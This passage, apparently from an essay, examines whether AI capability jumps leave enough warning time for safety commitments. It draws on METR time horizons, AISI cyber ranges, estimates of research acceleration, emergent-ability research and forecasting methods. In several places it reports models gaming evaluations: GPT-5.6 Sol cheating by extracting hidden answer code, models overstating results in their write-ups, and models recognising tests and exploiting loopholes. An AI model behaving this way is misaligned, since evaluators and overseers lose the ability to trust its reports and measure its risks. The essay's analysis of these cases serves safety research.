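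The researchers examined 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. Twenty had at least one substantial jump and fifteen had a large one. Many of these were doubtful because the earlier trend was too short or noisy to extend with confidence. Only ten events clearly departed from an established trend by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They included the first nuclear weapons, which were worth about 7,000 years of earlier progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate.

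Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Chess ratings rose so evenly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace (2020) in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The other trend was the error rate on ImageNet, which a neural network called AlexNet cut sharply in 2012. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that AlexNet was three to six years ahead of the trend, depending on how one measures error, but it had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

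This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a field with no jumps above the ten-year cutoff can still move too abruptly for a developer that relies on a buffer of a few months. The fourfold buffer in the earlier example lasted about seven months at the usual rate of progress, so a sudden gain worth more than seven months of progress could carry a model past it. The gain from AlexNet was several times that large, and so was the four-year departure in chess.

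Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and that in fourteen of those at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace described this as a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern holds for AI, a developer that has just seen a jump should expect faster progress afterwards and stop relying on its old estimate of how long a buffer lasts.

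The other pattern is that steady progress in one respect can cause a jump in another. Aeroplanes had been improving in speed and range for years before 1919, but none could cross the Atlantic nonstop. When one had the range, the record speed for crossing the ocean jumped to about four times that of the fastest liners. Similarly, Grace argued that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in military reach that came with the first intercontinental missile. A dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly if it needs several skills and a model lacks only one. A test of the whole task would then show little until the model gained the last skill, while separate tests of each skill could give some warning.

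### Does slow progress in games mean slow progress in general?

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, January 2015) predates AlphaGo's first win against a professional. It argued that if narrow systems usually take a long time to cross the human range, then general AI should take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and Go seemed to be following a similar path. Backgammon had taken about two decades, and machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually. Grace argued that combining many skills that each improve gradually would probably not make the total improve much faster.

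Yudkowsky popularised the opposing view, that the range of human ability is tiny. By most objective measures, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial compared with the immense gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. An AI that took years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might then go from average human to genius almost overnight.

The blogger Scott Alexander found both this argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. One possibility is that people are bad at chess. Our brains did not evolve for it, so a beginner plays almost as badly as possible and the distance to a grandmaster is large. But this does not explain why self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, since driving relies on things our brains do well.

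Alexander also considered whether computers only appear to linger at human level because they are superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others. If so, an average score is a bad guide to danger, because the superhuman part may be the part that matters. Another possibility is that human ability really does vary enormously, because humans are so far beyond other animals. AI would then cross the human range slowly if its progress stayed linear. But evolution would also have increased intelligence a great deal in a short time, so intelligence might be easy to scale up once the basic design is right. Alexander acknowledged that AI had not progressed like that so far, and did not claim to have settled the matter.

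Grace's essay contains some of the best objections to its conclusion. Chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough problems that they could all be exceptions. Grace also knew of a few cases in which AI had crossed the range in years rather than decades, but these were mostly easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and simple perception. ImageNet arguably belongs with them. Since each system was built for one purpose, none of them shows what happens when improving a single model raises many abilities at once.

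Slow progress in chess may also have reflected slow progress in hardware. Grace estimated that a chess program gained only 30 to 60 points from each doubling of computing power. At that rate, the 2,100 points between a beginner and Rybka would take 35 to 70 doublings if nothing else improved. A very rough calculation from human brain sizes suggested 300 points per doubling, which would reduce the total to seven doublings. Grace called the correlations behind this figure problematic, but the comparison shows how much a crossing time depends on the method used. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) found the same pattern in AlphaGo, where exponential growth in hardware produced at best linear growth in ratings. It concluded that faster progress would need better algorithms, and AlphaGo Zero introduced one later that year.

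Differences in funding also make Go an imperfect guide to current AI. For decades computer Go attracted small teams and little commercial interest, which probably slowed early progress. This may also have made the final rise steeper, because DeepMind brought resources that nobody had yet applied to the problem. AI companies now spend heavily on general-purpose models, which leaves less room for a newcomer to cause a similar jump by adding resources, but the models may pass through every skill level sooner.

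### From games to dangerous abilities

The warning time a safety framework provides depends on how long a model takes to get from the alert threshold to the danger threshold, not on how long AI takes to cross the whole human range. The two thresholds may be close together. Between 1957 and 2006, the best chess programs gained about 43 Elo points a year on average, so a 200-point buffer would have lasted nearly five years. Between its matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, AlphaGo gained 200 points roughly every seven weeks. AI took decades to cross the human range in both games, but the buffer would have left time to prepare only in chess.

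The danger threshold may also fall well within the range of human ability. In Karnofsky's example, a model becomes dangerous when it can guide someone without deep expertise through building a biological weapon. Some human experts could presumably provide that guidance already, so a model would not have to surpass the best of them. The time AI takes to go from amateur to superhuman would then overstate the warning time.

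There is also no Elo scale for such abilities. Researchers can date the progress of chess programs because people and machines have played many rated games, but there is no similar record of models advising would-be attackers. The medical case also shows that two reasonable tests can easily disagree about whether a program has reached expert level.

The very fast rises from amateur to superhuman play in Go and chess also depended on a computer's ability to play millions of games and score each one immediately. Some cyberattacks allow similar practice, since a computer can often check automatically whether an attack has worked. The crucial steps in making a biological weapon, however, take place in a laboratory, where experiments are slow and expensive. An AlphaZero-style rise within a single training run is therefore more plausible for hacking than for biology, although a model could still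 learn a great deal of biology from what people have already written.

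## How fast are general-purpose models crossing the human range now?

Game programs mostly took decades to get from beginner to champion. General-purpose language models have covered a comparable distance in mathematics and hacking within about three years, and have probably been improving faster since late 2025. No single Elo rating can cover everything these models do, so much of the evidence comes from METR's scale, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can finish.

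### Task length as a measure of ability

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on more than a hundred tasks. Each model then tries every task six times. Models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task is

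**p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β describes how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half, so h is its 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. A model with that horizon also does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes before it enlarged the set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

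The newsletter Understanding AI gives the values up to Claude Opus 4.6 in the table below. The last two are METR's own.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
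| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours (5 to 40), but see below |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.7 months. Measured from o1, it doubled every 3.4 months.

METR first estimated that models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with some sign of faster growth since 2024. It then updated its task set, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, reports a doubling every four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and every three months for 2025 models alone. A doubling every 3.5 months multiplies the horizon by about ten each year, compared with 3.3 at the seven-month rate.

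The post's author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. They could easily multiply the amount of this training while it used a small share of their computing power, but that would be much harder once it used a large share.

How much warning a developer gets depends heavily on the doubling time. Going from one-hour tasks to forty-hour tasks, about a working week, takes 5.3 doublings. If a company decided that a model able to complete forty-hour hacking tasks would be dangerous, and set its alert threshold at ten hours, it would have two doublings of warning.

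| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| From 1-hour to 40-hour tasks | 37 months | 18 months |
| From 10-hour to 40-hour tasks | 14 months | 7 months |
| Alert threshold that gives ten months' warning | 15 hours | 5.4 hours |

The company in the earlier example needed ten months' warning. At the old rate, an alert set at ten-hour tasks would have been early enough. At the faster rate, that alert would come three months too late, and the company would have to lower it to tasks of about five and a half hours.

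### The scale is running out

METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few long tasks. The upper end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is more than six times the lower end, a gap of 2.7 doublings. At 105 days per doubling, that is over nine months of progress, so a developer relying on this test alone could not tell whether it had no time left or most of a year.

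The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success, and 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last estimate. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

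METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. The scores are evidence for that conclusion, but the trend is much less useful, because estimating a new model's ability from the trend assumes that no jump has occurred.

Measuring at a 50% success rate can also mislead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50%, slightly more than the 12 in the table, but only one hour at 80%. He found the model slightly above trend at 50% but on trend or slightly below at 80%, so the fastest estimates of progress may be partly due to noise.

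The success rate that matters depends on the danger. A hacker who can check results automatically and try again may accept a model that fails half the time, or far more often. Someone attempting months of laboratory work needs a more reliable model.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. A real job usually depends on colleagues and on knowledge of what went before. METR's *Notes* describe a check on code that AI agents had written for a standard benchmark. The code passed the automatic tests, but the people who maintained the software would have rejected about half of it. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth at very different absolute levels. The doubling time is therefore a better guide to dangerous abilities than the horizon itself, though the doubling time could also differ for biology, where a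 model can't practise as it can on software.

### Crossing times in mathematics and cyber security

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved about 12% of the problems on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. By OpenAI's figures, o1 solved 74% that September. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

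Models went from failing most problems in a school competition to Olympiad gold in 14 months, and to one of the most famous problems in mathematics in another 16. The Olympiad is for school students, so the gold did not put AI above the best mathematicians. The 2026 results are better evidence that AI has passed them, at least on some kinds of problem.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. It finds that 32 of the top 100 were solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The most solved in any earlier year was four, and fewer than 32 were solved in total from 1992 to 2025. By the measure AI Impacts applied to other technologies, this is a jump of more than thirty years of progress at the earlier rate.

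The models' mathematical ability may have risen much less than the number of open problems they solved, because a small improvement can take a model from solving none to solving several.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, grades cyber security tasks from apprentice to expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it put models' average success on apprentice tasks at about 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. During 2025 it also tested the first model to complete an expert task, which normally requires more than ten years' experience. This was within two years of models failing most apprentice tasks, though they were still unreliable at that level.

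AISI has since concentrated on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended network. It then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

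AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had struggled to measure in June, failed every time. The newer models found routes that AISI had not planned. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

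Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result doesn't show that a customer could do the same to a real company. It also doesn't show that the models are better than the best human attackers. But Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it had seen the models carry out original security research and thought they could probably do more than it had measured.

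Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The first time AISI used it, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a solution until the following year.

The earlier warning budget allowed one month for testing and deciding, assuming a suitable test already existed. If the developer first has to build a harder test, and that takes as long as Zero Energy did, this stage would take six months instead of one. That would use up most of a 7.2-month buffer before anyone began work on a safeguard.

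### Has the rate of progress doubled?

Estimates of doubling time measure past progress, but a safety buffer depends on how fast models will improve while developers build the safeguards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on whether the pace is changing.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and use of AI. METR took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

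The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first would weaken the case for a doubling. METR judged overall that the rate on well-specified tasks was about twice the old one, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

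METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025. Outsiders can't properly check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

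In the earlier arithmetic, the fourfold buffer lasted 7.2 months when effective compute grew tenfold a year. If that was the old rate, and if points on the index translate steadily into effective compute, the buffer would shrink to 3.8 months at 1.9 times the speed, with an interval of 2.6 to 4.8 months. Even at the more cautious estimate of 1.4 times the speed, it would last 5.1 months, which is enough for the company in the example to test, decide and stop, but not enough to put in place safeguards that take six months to install.

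A company can widen its buffer only once it notices the acceleration. Growth sped up in October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026. Few people outside the companies had expected the acceleration. Mowshowitz recalled in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Soon after Mythos Preview appeared, Todd put AI's likely effect on the overall rate at about 1.2 times.

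Anthropic had better information. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 times in the report it published with Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that the company's July models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

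### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, drew a more alarming conclusion from the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she writes that a doubling of overall progress means AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

AI research assistants speed up algorithmic progress but not the growth in training computation. If each normally contributes half the growth in effective compute, the algorithmic contribution has to triple for total growth to double. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times because the measured speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

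Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra used, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of the two. Without extra computing power, doubling the rate therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so help from AI must keep growing to sustain the faster pace.

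Cotra roughly estimated that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. Staff reported a similar gain of twelvefold, but such self-reports are weak evidence. Todd pointed to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

If better models help researchers build still better models sooner, progress could compound. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in general, within a year. The extrapolation is naive in assuming that nothing else starts to hold the process back.

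Computing power is the most likely obstacle. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepted that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of a runaway acceleration. Progress has doubled without a severe shortage of computing power for experiments. This counts against the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck but doesn't rule out a shortage a little later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. The value of some algorithms may also become apparent only in very large training runs, which extra researchers can't make any cheaper.

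*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives another reason for caution. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

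Epoch AI's result is compatible with METR's finding, because a model can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Epoch AI tested whether a model could do original research alone, whereas METR measured a company in which people choose the directions and AI does a growing share of the work. Epoch AI's result is weaker evidence about Anthropic's best internal models, which may be well ahead of the ones it tested. But it counts against simply extending Cotra's loop, because at some point people would become the slowest part of the process unless models could also supply the ideas.

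The dispute over superintelligence matters less for an if-then commitment than it might seem, because even if the pace only doubles, the example buffer shrinks to 3.6 months, well short of the six months the safeguards take. If the pace doubled again, the buffer would last less than two months.

### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Wider buffers and quicker tests can make up for a faster trend but not for a large enough jump, so it matters whether the record shows a faster trend or a jump. The best test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6.

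Todd found that the new model represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index. Outside estimates that converted its score to Epoch AI's public index, which covers all developers, put it roughly on trend. One of Todd's readers pointed out that both findings rest on the same underlying scores. Anthropic had previously lagged on the public index, so a model could be well ahead of the company's own record while only catching up with the field. A company's safety buffer depends mainly on its own record.

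Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training computation. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large. Todd also used Anthropic's index to predict that the model would have a time horizon of around 40 hours. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours includes that figure, but also values that would mean no acceleration.

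Later models made a one-off jump less convincing as the whole explanation. Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview and an unchanged rate afterwards, but that the unreleased models in METR's data were not, because they kept improving along a steeper line. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well. dprkay thought the true multiple had been nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and had only recently reached two. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

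The broad indices therefore show fast, fairly steady progress that sped up in late 2025, perhaps with an additional jump equal to about four months of progress. None of the general measures shows a jump equal to several years of progress. Progress on individual tasks looks much more abrupt. For example, success on Zero Energy went from none to complete between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

A four-month step is large compared with the buffers in the early frameworks, though small by the standards of technological history. If a company's previous model had been just short of the alert threshold, a gain worth six months would have carried the next model five-sixths of the way through the 7.2-month buffer. The company would then have had about five weeks left before the danger threshold at the old rate of progress, or less than three at twice that rate.

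## Can tests show a jump before it happens?

Scores on individual tasks can jump between one model and the next, as they did on Zero Energy, while broad indices of ability rise fairly steadily. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps are real changes in the models or a result of the scoring method. If an underlying measure rises more smoothly, a developer could in principle track it and see a dangerous ability coming.

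### Emergent abilities and the scoring problem

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero on three-digit addition as training computation increased tenfold several times, and then did far better than chance.

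A failed test can mislead developers about what a larger model of similar design could do. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with much the same design and about eight times the computation.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent. If the test gives credit only for a perfect result, the expected score is

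**P(success) = p^L**

For a ten-step task, this gives the following scores.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

From 60% to 95%, each row of the table halves the previous row's error rate. The model improves at a constant pace, but its score on the whole task rises from almost zero to 60%. On a test with 100 such tasks, the weakest model in the table would more likely than not have no successes, and would look as if it lacked the ability entirely.

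Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jump in GPT-3's arithmetic ability depended on how it was measured. When they counted the wrong digits in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, performance improved smoothly as the models grew. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, drew a broad conclusion in its article on the work, writing in a heading that artificial general intelligence "Will Be Foreseeable".

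Later research found signs of abrupt jumps even on continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer, which changes continuously. On two broad exams, performance still stayed flat until pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text, fell below a certain point. Pretraining loss has since been proposed as a measure for pacing AI development. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order their training. The models' results on long addition problems fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure, so whether a training run produces an ability can depend partly on chance.

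*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this work in November and concluded that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes during single training runs, both on continuous measures and inside models.

The size of real jumps matters more for safety than whether any exist. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to over 90% in one step, and the two it describes each followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation. On most tasks with reported emergence, the gain was no more than 50 percentage points. Zero Energy has since added a more worrying case, in which success went from none to complete within five months. Breaking into a network takes a long chain of successful steps, so part of that rise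 may come from the arithmetic in the table, but the finished attack would have been just as effective.

### Who is watching the smooth measure?

A smooth underlying measure gives warning only if someone tracks it and knows which value is dangerous. For a ten-step attack, a developer would need to identify the steps beforehand, test each one, and work out how reliable each must be for the whole attack to be practical. A rise in per-step reliability from 90% to 95% looks minor on a chart, but it raises the chance of completing the attack from 35% to 60%.

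Real tasks also don't fit the formula exactly because, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, errors are not really independent. A model that corrects its mistakes will score higher than the values in the table, and one that always fails at a particular step will score zero.

A measure that shows smooth progress is easier to find after a jump than before. Google DeepMind acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the focus on smooth measures may be hindsight bias, since researchers often look for one only after the ordinary score has jumped. People also tend to care about the score that jumps. A cyberattack that gets through nine of its ten stages may do little harm, and slight improvements at each stage don't show when a model will complete the tenth.

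Google DeepMind bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability grows fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are rare, moderate in size and confined to narrow skills. But the assumption doesn't cover how fast ability grows from month to month. If AI speeds up research, ability could rise smoothly with research effort and still rise abruptly in calendar time. Safeguards take months to build, so a developer could be right about continuity and still not have enough time to build them. Google DeepMind says AI would have to speed up the safety work as well.

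### How accurate are capability forecasts?

The simplest forecasting method is to extend a trend across models. Google DeepMind's review cites a 2024 study by Owen, which predicted average scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. In the earlier example of a weapons test with an alert threshold of 60 and a danger threshold of 80, an error that large would equal the whole safety buffer. Gadre and colleagues, whom the review also cites, predicted a model's average error rate over 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of its training computation. But both results concern averages, while a danger threshold usually concerns one ability, and scores on single tasks are often unpredictable even when the average can be predicted.

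A forecast based on a trend can also fail if something changes the trend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this as a basic limit of forecasting from trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale and found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But every model that had set a new record since October 2024 was a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, so the trend may already have changed.

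Another method forecasts rare behaviour from a small sample. A model that almost always refuses a dangerous request may still have a tiny chance of answering it, and a few requests will have a much higher chance than the rest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured these chances for a small set of requests, tracked how the highest ones grew as the set got larger, and used that pattern to estimate the highest chance in a much larger set. Using 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. Across all misuse settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

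A developer can use this method to estimate how often a finished model's refusals will fail once millions of people use it. The method assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, so it may underestimate how often someone who learns from each refusal will succeed. It also doesn't predict what the next model will be able to do.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability would appear, using small models that could only guess at the task. They fine-tuned these models on examples of the task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than before. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to almost no examples to estimate how good a model would have to be before it could do the task without fine-tuning.

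In some cases, the prediction worked for models with up to four times as much training computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that gives about seven months' notice, less than the ten months the company in the earlier example needed. At hundredfold growth, it gives less than four months. Snell and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmarks where they already knew larger models had gained the ability. To use it for a weapons-related skill, a developer would have to assemble training examples of that skill and trust a forecast that nobody could yet check.

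The earliest signs of a jump might appear inside the model. In a well-studied laboratory case called grokking, a small network memorises its training examples and fails on new ones for a long time, then suddenly succeeds. Researchers who analysed such a network found that the mechanism for solving the problem had developed gradually while the test score stayed flat. A developer who could recognise that mechanism would have had a warning, but the researchers knew what to look for only because they had studied the finished network. Barez and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence for such early signs is retrospective in this way, and that forecasting of dangerous abilities remains underdeveloped.

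### Abilities that arrive after training

All these forecasts concern the next model, but better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can also improve an existing one. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. Extra computation during use has produced particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

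Snell and colleagues' method works because fine-tuned models show an ability that models without fine-tuning gain only later, in some cases with four times the training computation. A developer with a fourfold buffer could therefore test a model without fine-tuning, find it just below the alert threshold, and have no buffer left once someone fine-tuned it. Davidson and colleagues had estimated even larger gains for most of the techniques they reviewed.

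Using more computation when running a model can have a similar effect without changing the model. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, and its attempts are independent, twenty attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. This helps attackers only if they can easily tell which attempt worked, as they often can in hacking.

A developer that tests its models with known techniques has to keep retrying the techniques that failed on smaller models. Wei and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step was no better than asking for the answer directly until models reached about 100 billion parameters. Fine-tuning to follow instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved only much larger ones. A company that had dropped either technique after trying it on a small model would have underestimated the large one.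 Google DeepMind noted that step-by-step reasoning improves smoothly with scale when researchers average over many tasks, so a company that kept measuring it could have anticipated that it would overtake direct answering.

Techniques that outsiders discover are harder to prepare for. Google DeepMind warned that if one works through ordinary access to a model already on sale, many users could suddenly have abilities that nobody has tested for safety. The buffer would then shrink as soon as the technique spread, and the developer might learn of it only when everyone else did.

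### Tests that can no longer rule out danger

Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. Tests can also become saturated, meaning that several models score close to full marks and the test can no longer show which of them is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

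Saturation matters especially for safety tests because many can only rule danger out, and they can no longer do that once models pass them. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

The way models solve the problems on a saturated test may still provide useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used questions that the leading older models had all answered correctly. An AI judge compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder questions. Assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one would have given a squared error 5.3 times as large.

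The method was much less reliable when the researchers applied it to earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten cases, and it underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. So it failed when a new kind of model appeared, which is when a developer would most need it. It also depends on access to the models' reasoning, which companies don't always show to outsiders. Without that access, the error roughly tripled or quadrupled in coding, cyber security and science.

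Some abilities have no good test. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey was too small, and its questions too coarse, to reveal much about the level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It asked Anthropic to report measures that would give earlier warning.

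### What novices did with AI in a real laboratory

Tests can also exaggerate danger. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

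For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%).

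The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because much laboratory skill is easier to show than to describe. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% versus 55%), but the difference could be due to chance.

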